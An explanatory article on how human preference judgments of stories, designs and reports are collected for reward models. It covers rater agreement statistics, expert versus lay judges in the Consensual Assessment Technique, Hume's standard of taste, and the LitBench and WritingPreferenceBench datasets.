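# Collecting human judgments of creative and aesthetic quality: rater disagreement, expert and lay raters, and the limits of pairwise comparison

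## How judgments of taste are collected and measured

Developers of AI models that write short stories, generate images and lay out app screens need a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. Software can check a proof or test a program, but no comparable check exists for a story or a poster, so developers ask people. They show a person two outputs for the same request, record which one the person prefers, and use thousands of these records to train the model or compare it with others. Training on these records is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

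Each record begins as one person's opinion, though it looks like a measurement of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels in general as judgments that people make under instructions, in a particular culture and under time pressure, and notes that two reasonable people may disagree. How much this matters depends on how developers collect the judgments and on calculations that published results often reduce to a single percentage.

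### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a language model for a 300-word story about two sisters clearing out their father's garage. The model writes two versions. Story A stops in the middle of an argument, and story B ends with the sisters making up. A rater reads both and picks A. The dataset records a preference pair, which consists of the request, the chosen story and the rejected story. It usually omits the rater's reasons and how much better A seemed. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both stories may be poor.

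Next the developers train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. They typically take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen texts tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Developers build it to score stories that no person has judged, because human reading is slow and expensive.

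The generator then writes many new stories, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the generator toward stories that score well. A penalty keeps the generator from drifting too far from where it started. The rater who picked story A doesn't see this process, but that choice slightly influences every story the model writes afterward. Some newer methods fit the generator directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the best known of these methods, Direct Preference Optimization, still relies on the same formula for turning choices into scores.

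### What raters do, and who they are

The simplest judgment is a choice between two items. It is called a forced choice if the rater cannot declare a tie. A graded choice also records how strongly the rater prefers one item. Lambert gives a five-step scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-step scale from early work at Anthropic. Because the eight-step scale has no middle step, it is a forced choice that also records strength. Developers commonly discard the strength by reducing the answer to a win or loss before training on it.

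A rating puts one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. It lets a rater record that two stories are both bad, which a choice between them cannot do. Developers can also turn ratings into preference pairs, for instance by matching the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. But one person's 4 may be another person's 3. Comparisons avoid that problem. They are also popular because researchers assume that people find it easier to compare than to score, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025).

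Rankings extend the comparison to several items at once. A rater who orders four posters has implicitly judged six pairs. For *TASTE*, a dataset of AI-generated graphic design, Zhu and Hirsch (2026) had professional designers rank the outputs of four image models. Raters can also write comments or edit the work themselves, and *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) describes ways to convert designers' comments, sketches and edits into preference pairs. Richer forms take more effort per judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this trade-off between richness and efficiency as fundamental, meaning better engineering will not remove it.

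Some raters are users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, the public site Arena collects votes on pairs of anonymous models and allows ties, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and log which one the user selects. These users have the advantage of judging responses to their own requests, but nobody knows much about them. Other raters are paid crowd workers recruited online, annotators whom a company has trained on written guidelines, or professionals in the relevant field. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, and gives the example of a small six-week contract that costs about half a million dollars. He also raises the unsettled question of whether paid workers with instructions report what the instructions favour or what they themselves like.

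The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the source of the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If no rater in the pool notices faulty metre in a line of verse, the labels carry no information about metre, and collecting more labels from the same pool will not add any.

### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace its route from sports and psychology into machine learning. Each item *i* has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* depends only on the difference between the two scores:

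$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If the reward model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4, the formula uses the difference of 0.8 to give A a 69% chance of winning. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so the scores can be used to estimate how likely one story is to beat the other, but they don't show whether either story is good.

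Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the actual choice a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If a reward model gives A a 0.69 probability of being preferred, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, when the rater picks A, and −log 0.31, about 1.17, when the rater picks B. The size of each correction to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the option the rater didn't pick. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a correction of 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it with a correction of 0.69. If 100 raters judge this pair and 69 choose A, the corrections cancel, because 69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69. A reward model free to fit this pair exactly therefore settles where its predicted probability equals the share of votes, and disagreement among raters appears only as a smaller gap between the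 two scores.

What happens to that gap later depends on the penalty that ties the generator to its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard result. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and β the weight of the penalty, the best possible new generator produces an output *y* for a request *x* with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

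A modest majority among raters can become near-uniformity in what the generator writes. Suppose it originally produced stories A and B equally often. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.8, A makes up 69% of the times it produces either story, matching the raters' vote. With β = 0.2, the odds become $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so it almost never produces B instead of A, although almost a third of the raters preferred B. With no penalty, it produces only the top-scoring output.

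### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of items on which they give the same answer. The trouble is that two people flipping coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

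Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Suppose two editors compare 100 pairs of opening paragraphs and agree on 62. If each picks the left-hand paragraph about half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. They agreed on 12 more than that, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 12/50, or 0.24. The figures are similar in *DesignPref* (2025), a dataset of designers' choices between app screens, where designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average, with a kappa of 0.248.

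A kappa as low as 0.25 can occur even when every pair has a clear majority favourite. If three quarters of people would choose the favourite in each pair, two random raters agree when both side with the majority (0.75² = 56.25%) or both with the minority (0.25² = 6.25%), for a total of 62.5%. Agreement is also 62.5% in a collection where everyone chooses the same item in a quarter of the pairs and chooses at random in the rest (25% plus half of 75%). Kappa is 0.25 in both collections, so it cannot be used alone to determine whether raters share a majority preference on every pair or only on a few.

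Kappa also depends on how often raters use each answer. If two raters each mark 90% of images "acceptable", chance alone gives 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so observed agreement of 90% yields a kappa of only 0.44. If the answers were split evenly, the same 90% would yield 0.80. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) conclude in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. Uneven answers are less of a problem for forced choices than for ratings, because shuffling which item appears on the left keeps the split between "left" and "right" answers nearly even.

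Studies with more than two raters often report Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea, or Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For complete data on unordered categories, the choice hardly matters. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated 81 situations and found no appreciable difference between the two. When they deleted half the ratings at random in three of those situations, alpha stayed accurate but Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%. This is relevant to large crowd datasets, where hardly any raters judge every item.

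Alpha can also account for how far apart two answers are. Suppose two raters score four posters from 1 to 4, the first giving 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second 2, 1, 4, 3. Their scores differ by one step on every poster. Alpha is −0.17, worse than chance, if only exact matches count as agreement, but 0.65 if disagreement grows with the square of the distance between scores. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports an alpha for designers' choices on a four-step scale of 0.104 when the order of the steps is ignored and 0.265 when it is taken into account.

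Kendall's tau is the common measure of agreement between rankings. Suppose one designer orders four posters A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, B, D. They agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average zero. Tau is closely related to kappa. The designers agree on 83% of the pairs, and kappa would also be 0.67 if chance agreement were set at one half.

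### When majorities go in a circle

Agreement measures describe how often raters coincide. They do not guarantee that the group as a whole has a ranking. Take three raters and three posters:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters compare posters A, B and C in pairs. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A two-to-one majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. Each rater's own preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each poster a single score, which always puts the posters in order.

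A cycle in real data may be due to chance. If three people ranked three posters at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle. Before drawing any conclusion, a researcher has to compare the observed number of cycles with the number that random raters would produce, as Zhu and Hirsch do with their designers' rankings.

### Sixteen experts and 5,651 pairs of reports

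Agreement also varies with the subject. A study from outside the arts shows this more cleanly than most because the same pool of people judged everything under the same rules. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. The requests varied widely, and one was to identify the real breed of cat that most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat and that breed's usual eye colour.

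The procedure is a good example of a careful forced choice. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, first practised on 20 pairs and had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of them. In the main task they saw a request and two reports side by side, in random order and with any trace of the source model removed. They read both reports in full, chose one, and wrote a short reason. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the researchers flagged any judgment made in under three. The experts could not choose a tie. Allowing ties in a pilot had made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided the label.

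With this careful procedure, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, a kappa of 0.428. All three experts agreed on 57.8%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If the two answers were used equally often, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 75% for law and 67% for the arts.

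Eight percentage points is a real but modest difference. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each request, because a model learns little from easy pairs. Agreement on randomly chosen reports would presumably be higher. The experts were also judging prose about the arts rather than works of art. Their guidelines told them to settle conflicts by considering first how well a report answered the request, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence, and did not list beauty as a criterion. Agreement still fell for the arts, which suggests that the subject itself leaves more room for differing views, even among people following the same guidelines.

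Lv and colleagues go on to treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their own best model matches the experts' label on 65.7% of test pairs, and they attribute most of its remaining errors to pairs that are truly ambiguous. The figures do not establish this. The model has to predict what a *majority of three* chose, whereas 71.4% is how often *two individuals* agree, and the relation between the two depends on where the disagreement lies. The two kinds of collection described earlier, with the numbers fitted to this study, make the point:

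| | Every pair splits people about 83 to 17 | 43% of pairs have a clear winner, the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three raters are unanimous | 57% | 57% |
| Best possible match with the majority label | 92% | 71% |
| Labels that a second panel of three would reverse | 15% | 29% |

The 71% figure is a ceiling only in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, a perfect model could reach 92%, and most of the actual model's errors would come from the model itself. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but three votes per pair can't show where, because both columns predict the same rate of unanimous panels, close to the 57.8% that the researchers observed. Five or ten votes per pair would begin to distinguish them.

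The last row of the table shows that if the researchers had drawn three other experts from the same pool for each pair, between one in seven and two in seven labels would have been reversed. This is despite the experts being trained, sharing guidelines, and judging documents that, unlike much creative writing, have a question to answer. The finished dataset doesn't distinguish pairs that split the panel two to one from pairs on which everyone agreed. A reward model learns from both, and the generator then learns from the reward model. Where raters disagree, the label depends on who was asked, and switching from crowd workers to novelists, for example, could change the labels much more than a fresh draw from the same pool.

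When people judge stories, pictures and screens, it matters how much they agree about the same work, and how much of their disagreement is stable taste rather than noise. It also matters whether professional training changes their judgments or only makes them more confident. Because much of the data consists of one person picking one of two things, it matters what that choice leaves out.

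## Expert judges in creativity research: the Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists who study creativity had to score poems and collages long before reward models existed, and they also had no answer key. In 1982 the social psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a method that doesn't need one, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people who know the field score what others have made. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, a critical review of the method, quote her definition: a product is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative".

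Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) restated the technique's rules in *Consensual Assessment*. Judges must know the field, though they needn't produce outstanding work themselves. They score alone, without training or criteria from the researchers. They compare each product with the others in the set, because a student's ten-minute poem would score near the bottom against the best poetry ever written. Each judge sees the products in a different random order, since a shared order could itself make the scores agree. When researchers try a new task, the judges also score technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researchers can check that "creative" doesn't simply mean "well made" or "I like it".

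The technique deliberately leaves creativity undefined. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, reprint the instructions that John Baer gave to judges of student stories. He told them that creativity probably overlaps with imagery, organisation and even grammar, that they need not defend their scores, and that "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery". By contrast, the experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues first had to match the researchers' answers on practice pairs. Amabile's rules forbid this, because judges trained this way may agree only because they have learned the researchers' answers.

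### Why a panel is more consistent than its members

In an early test of the method, psychologists, art teachers and artists scored collages by 22 girls. Cseh and Jeffries report a reliability of 0.73 for the psychologists and 0.88 for the art teachers. Researchers usually accept 0.70 or more. Baer and colleagues asked 13 writers, editors, teachers and psychologists to score work by American eighth-graders, and found reliabilities of 0.940 for 103 stories and 0.868 for 102 poems.

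These figures look far better than the kappas of 0.25 to 0.43 among designers and report readers, but they measure something else. They are values of Cronbach's alpha, which differs from Krippendorff's alpha despite the name. It estimates how closely a panel's *average* scores would match those of another panel of the same size from the same pool. Each judge's score has a part that the judges share and a part that is the judge's own. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the individual parts partly cancel. If there are *n* judges, and the scores of any two correlate at *r* on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the panel:

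$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

When *r* is 0.33, a single judge has a reliability of 0.33 and a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.83, although each judge on the panel is individually no more reliable.

Applying the formula in reverse to the alphas gives the typical correlation between two of Baer's judges, about 0.55 for stories and 0.34 for poems. Baer and colleagues also drew three pairs of judges at random for each genre and found much higher correlations, averaging 0.76 for stories and 0.66 for poems. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, but the alphas are probably the better guide because they use all thirteen judges, who form 78 possible pairs, rather than just three pairs.

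If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two judges whose scores correlate at 0.34 would put two randomly chosen poems in the same order about 61% of the time. For stories, the figure is about 68%. A panel can therefore be highly reliable even though its members often disagree, but a dataset with one vote per pair is only as reliable as an individual judge.

### Ten poets, ten fiction writers and 106 students

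Experts are scarce and expensive, so many researchers would rather use students as judges. Two studies tested whether students can replace experts. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) used poems, and *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) used short fiction. The same 205 college students wrote the poems and the stories, with ten minutes for each. The poem was a "SciFaiku", a haiku on a science-fiction theme, and the story had to be called either "2305" or "Execution".

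Ten published poets scored the poems, and ten published writers scored the stories. In each study 106 other students also scored the work for course credit. The two groups of student raters match in number, sex and age, so they appear to be the same people, which makes the comparison between genres cleaner than usual. The correlations between two individual judges in this table come from running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards:

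| | Poems | Short fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 205 | 203 |
| Reliability of 10 experts | 0.832 | 0.924 |
| Reliability of 10 students | 0.575 | 0.533 |
| Reliability of all 106 students | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between two students | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between the expert and student averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Two experts agree about as well here as in Baer's study, although the judges and the writers were different. Students agree much less. Two students would order a random pair of poems the same way about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But averaging over 106 students makes their joint ranking of the poems more reliable than the poets' ranking.

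The students also ranked the poems differently from the poets. The correlation of 0.22 between the two groups means their scores share only about 5% of their variation, compared with 50% for the stories. Noise can't account for the gap, because correcting for the unreliability of both averages raises the correlation only to about 0.24 for poems and 0.77 for stories. Recruiting another thousand students would therefore bring their average hardly any closer to that of the poets. Kaufman and colleagues recognise that the students seem to have shared a standard of their own.

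The researchers suggest that students' ratings come closer to experts' for fiction than for poetry because more students read fiction. That is plausible, but the stories may also have been easier to tell apart. Anyone can see when a story written in ten minutes breaks off halfway or loses its plot, while a poem of 17 syllables gives readers less to notice. The experts also agreed less about the poems than about the stories, which familiarity with the genre doesn't explain.

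The poets' lower ratings may not show that they had higher standards than the students, as Kaufman and colleagues concluded. The poets gave the poems an average of 3.09 and the students gave 4.47. But the students' highest average for any poem was 6.88, which is impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 6, so the students may have used a longer scale. The instructions also asked raters to spread the poems evenly over the six levels, and anyone who did so would average 3.5, however strict their standards. The correlations don't depend on the length of the scale.

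In a follow-up, *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) used the same stories to test how much expertise a judge needs. They recruited 41 people with some relevant background: English teachers, two groups of trainee teachers, and students who did research on creativity. This group's average ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of the professional writers. The follow-up's figure for all 106 of the original students was 0.72, while random groups of ten of them averaged 0.56, with a range from 0.22 to 0.76. The formula predicts most of that drop, because averaging fewer students' ratings cancels out less noise.

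The ten trainee elementary-school teachers weren't studying literature, yet they reached 0.80, higher than any of the 100 random groups of students. Some practice in reading school work may be enough for judging stories at this level. But the researchers paid the trainees, while the original students had about 400 pieces to score for course credit. Skimming would also lower the students' agreement with the experts, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill.

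Results from other fields are mixed. In the same paper, first-year engineering students' ratings of the creativity of mousetraps correlated at only 0.52 with those of professional engineers, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with five mousetraps. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts agreed with one another no better than three novices did. They also report Amabile's finding that artists were not clearly more consistent than other people in scoring collages. They conclude that expertise only sometimes increases agreement, and that nobody yet knows when it matters.

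### From agreement to quality

Researchers use these panels because they take expert agreement as a sign of quality. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People who know a field can recognise creative work in it.
2. The judges did not confer and had no definition to follow, so they took their scores neither from one another nor from the researchers.
3. Their scores agreed all the same.
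4. The best explanation is that they were responding to something in the works.
5. Because the judges know the field, that something is creative quality.

The third premise usually holds, but Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, describe a study of children's musical compositions in which music teachers agreed with one another and three composers did not. The fourth is hard to dispute, since random scores would not produce reliabilities of 0.9. But the first four premises can't establish quality by themselves. The 106 students also worked independently and without a definition, and their average was more reliable than the poets' average. The two groups ranked the same poems in nearly unrelated orders, so if reliable agreement were enough, both rankings would have to be correct.

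The argument therefore depends on the judges' competence, as Kaufman and Baer accept. They write that if non-experts agreed that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, that would show only reliability, whereas agreement among experts is also evidence of validity, meaning that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Hennessey and colleagues go further and make agreement among appropriate judges "equivalent to construct validity" by definition. Researchers can decide what to call creative this way, but the definition doesn't establish whether the poets' favourite poems are better than the students' favourites. The 2008 poetry paper is more cautious and acknowledges that experts who agree may still be using inappropriate standards.

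Shared schooling could also explain the agreement. The second premise rules out copying during the study but not years of similar instruction before it. All ten poets had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. Of the ten fiction writers, five had a master's degree in creative writing and three had a doctorate in English. According to Cseh and Jeffries, Amabile herself holds that people acquire a field's standards through education and experience, so the poets might agree because they were taught similar standards.

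An experiment by Dollinger and Shafran suggests that people can quickly learn to score as experts do. Five people with backgrounds in psychology saw 16 drawings along with the scores that experts had given them. They then scored 20 other drawings, and their average scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. Kaufman and colleagues point out that the experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so much of the agreement may have existed before the training. Quick learning also wouldn't prove that the experts' standard is arbitrary, because examples can teach people to see differences they had missed.

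The objection is weaker for fiction than for poetry. Students without the writers' training ranked the stories much as the writers did, so professional training can't explain their agreement. Students and poets barely agreed on the poems, and these data can't show whether the poets perceived more or had merely learned a particular taste. Comparing experts with different training would help. In Amabile's collage study, artists' judgments correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' and 0.44 with psychologists', so part of the judgment carried over between professions, though the study used only 22 collages.

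### Hume's case for practised critics

The best-known defence of expert taste is much older. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* dates to 1757, David Hume argues that some people judge art better than others and that their joint verdict sets the standard. Readers often cite him for the opposite view because the essay says that the beauty of things "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them". In that line, Hume is describing the view that every person's taste is as right as any other's. He replies in the next paragraph that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton.

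Hume agrees that beauty is a feeling and not a property of the object, but he thinks that objects have qualities naturally suited to produce the feeling, and that some people detect these qualities better. In his example, taken from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

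Hume thinks a good critic needs a similar delicacy of perception, along with good sense, practice in the particular art, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Practice matters because first impressions of a work are confused, and comparison matters because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude one. Hume's account supports the first premise of the argument from agreement and suggests why ten poets might see differences between short poems that students miss. It is harder to ensure that the poets are free from prejudice, because they may have learned from the same teachers.

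The key in the wine barrel is evidence that doesn't depend on the tasters, and a panel scoring student poems has no such evidence. Hume relies instead on whether a work continues to please over time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite changes of government, religion and language. This record partly answers the schooling objection, though schools in Paris and London also taught their pupils to admire Homer. Poems written in ten minutes have no such record, and Kaufman and Baer accept that experts at another time might score the same work differently.

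The wine story also shows why agreement is an imperfect test of skill. One man tasted leather and the other iron, so a researcher who asked them to name the fault would have recorded a disagreement, although both were right. Hume also thinks people can differ in their preferences without either being mistaken. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can decide between such preferences. If he is right, some of the disagreement between two poets whose scores correlate at 0.33 comes from neither error nor lack of training, and averaging their scores removes it along with the mistakes.

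## Two story datasets: Reddit votes and trained annotators

A panel of ten writers can judge two hundred very short stories, but training a reward model takes tens of thousands of comparisons. The LitBench dataset avoids the cost of hiring annotators by using votes that Reddit readers had already cast. WritingPreferenceBench instead uses a few trained annotators and keeps only their clearest judgments. The two papers, both from 2025, reach opposite conclusions about whether a model judges writing better when it first writes out its reasons.

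### From upvotes to preference pairs

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post story prompts, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turns these votes into preference pairs by matching two stories that answer the same prompt and marking the one with more votes as the winner. No reader had to compare the two stories. The researchers infer the preference from separate vote counts, so they need rules for deciding when a difference in votes indicates a preference.

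They first dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, because small counts are noisy. They also dropped stories under 50 words and very long ones. They then required the winner to lead by at least 25% of its own votes, so a story needs at least 14 upvotes to beat one with 10.

A percentage rule is unreliable when vote counts are low. If two equally popular stories collect 24 votes between them, chance alone would produce a split of 14 to 10 or wider about 54% of the time. With 240 votes, a split of 140 to 100 or wider would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, yet the rule treats both cases alike. Many of the losing stories in LitBench have close to 10 votes, but some winners have far more, so this problem affects only part of the dataset.

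Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the winner was posted later and had therefore gathered more votes in less time. This correction is sensible, but it means that the first story in a thread can never be a winner and the last can never be a loser, regardless of quality. A later story may also still win for reasons other than being better, for example because its author has followers who look for it.

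After these steps, the longer story was the winner in 65.25% of pairs, so a model could have scored 65% by always picking the longer one. To prevent this, the researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded at least 30% of them, so that winners were longer about as often as they were shorter. The timing rule may have caused part of the imbalance, since a long story takes longer to write and tends to appear later. Longer stories may also have won partly because they were better, with fuller characters or better endings. If so, balancing the pairs removed evidence of quality along with the bias.

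The finished training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories, all posted before 2023. The test set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 later stories.

### What an upvote counts

A story's votes depend on how many people read it and what share of them liked it. If 1,000 people read story A and 5% upvote it, it gets 50 votes. If 200 people read story B and 15% upvote it, it gets 30. LitBench would record A as the winner, although B's readers were three times as likely to upvote it. Reddit also tends to show highly voted replies near the top of a thread, where more people see them, so an early lead can bring a story more votes.

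Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social dynamics, humour, posting time and an author's reputation can all affect votes. Reputation is hard to separate from skill. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that readers of an online news forum favoured comments by people with more followers, but could not determine whether this was "a quality or reputational effect". *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of feedback on Reddit, treats a post's score as a sign of the community's approval, not a guarantee of quality.

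In their preprint, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and say that the dataset reflects the consensus of these groups. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed that winners often had a twist or a good joke, while losers tended to feel dry or confusing. Bad grammar seldom explained the result.

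To check whether votes track writing quality, the researchers looked for features of the text that predict the winner. Stories did better if they showed a character's inner thoughts, referred to themselves as stories, or had witty and darkly funny dialogue. Stories that stayed focused on a first-person narrator did worse, and this was the largest effect they list. A simple model based on 32 learned features predicted the winner 61.2% of the time.

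Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels capture aspects of writing quality and not only popularity. The evidence is weaker than they suggest because the analysis used only the text of the stories, so it could not have detected even a large effect of posting time or an author's fame. The lower votes for first-person narration also seem to reflect the forum's taste more than a flaw in the writing, since much admired fiction uses it.

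### What the 78% measures

The best reward model trained on LitBench, a Bradley–Terry model, picks the higher-voted story in 78% of test pairs. The researchers also tested LLM judges, general language models given instructions but not trained on the pairs. The best of these judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, while small open models scored around 60%.

With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error is only about two percentage points, so the trained model's five-point lead is probably real. But the lead could reflect familiarity with r/WritingPrompts more than better literary judgment, since the trained model had seen 43,827 examples of what this forum likes and the judges had a short set of instructions. Researchers also can't compare 78% with a ceiling based on how often two readers agree, because public vote counts don't show who voted for what.

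Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a small reward model on less filtered versions of the data. Without the timing rule, its accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule but no length balancing, it reached 70%, and the model usually scored the longer story higher. Both versions produced lower accuracy than the fully filtered data, even though they contained many more pairs.

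However, the test set had gone through the same filters as the full training set. A model generally does better when its training data resemble its test data, so these results can't show which labels reflect quality better. On a test set without length balancing, picking the longer story would have helped. The experiment does show that vote data contain a strong length signal and that a reward model will learn it unless someone removes it.

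A study with crowd workers gives a more independent check. For each of 40 prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories, and their reward model selected the best and the worst. 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain then compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the reward model ranked best 56.4% of the time and the one it ranked worst 43.6% of the time. The preprint gave these figures as 57% and 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices were no better than chance.

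The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so 56.4% is a weak result. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a score difference of only 0.26. The stories may have been too similar, since two related models wrote all of them, or crowd workers may want different things from fiction than Reddit voters do. The reward model may also be unreliable outside the forum. Fein and colleagues tested it on five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly of AI-generated text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four sets and 67% on the fifth.

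These results suggest that the model has at best a slight ability to judge new AI-written stories, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that human evaluation confirmed this ability. Other researchers still use the dataset to judge AI-written stories. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them using a reward model whose instructions describe what Reddit users typically upvote. Later papers can also misstate the origin of the labels, as when *UniCreative* (2026) describes LitBench's preferences as "expert-annotated".

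### Eleven annotators and a strict filter

WritingPreferenceBench uses paid annotators and contains only AI-written texts. Researchers at ByteDance and the open-source community M-A-P built it and describe it in *Beyond Correctness* (2025, revised 2026). They wrote requests in 51 categories, including poems, fantasy stories, advertisements and meeting minutes, and had 20 models answer each request five times. The final dataset has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

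Eleven annotators judged the texts, four working in English and seven in Chinese. They first spent eight hours in training, where they learned a scoring guide, practised on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements. Under Amabile's technique, judges may not be trained this way. After the training, they scored each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and good enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed or off-topic.

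The researchers accepted a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. They also checked for confounding differences, such as a large gap in length.

Agreement between two of three people sounds demanding, but if each person had to choose one text, at least two would always agree. The condition excludes pairs here only because annotators can give both texts the same score. The required gap does more of the work. If it applies to the average of the three annotators' scores, which is the natural reading, the rule works like this:

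| Score for A minus score for B, by annotator | Average gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| +2, +2, −1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| +1, +1, −1 | 0.33 | No |
| +2, +1, −2 | 0.33 | No |

A pair that splits the annotators two to one stays in the dataset only if the majority's preference is strong enough to outweigh the dissenter's. An experimental story that delights one annotator and annoys another will tend to be removed, because their scores cancel. Most pairs of about equal quality will also be removed.

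This selection makes the labels more reliable, and a new annotator with the same training would probably agree with most of them. But it also removes many of the cases where people's tastes differ, although *Beyond Correctness* presents the dataset as a test of subjective preference. The remaining pairs are comparatively easy, and they mostly test whether a model can recognise a clear verdict by people who learned the same scoring guide.

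Contested pairs are common when nobody filters them out. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators compare stories by two versions of the same model on 500 prompts. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons.

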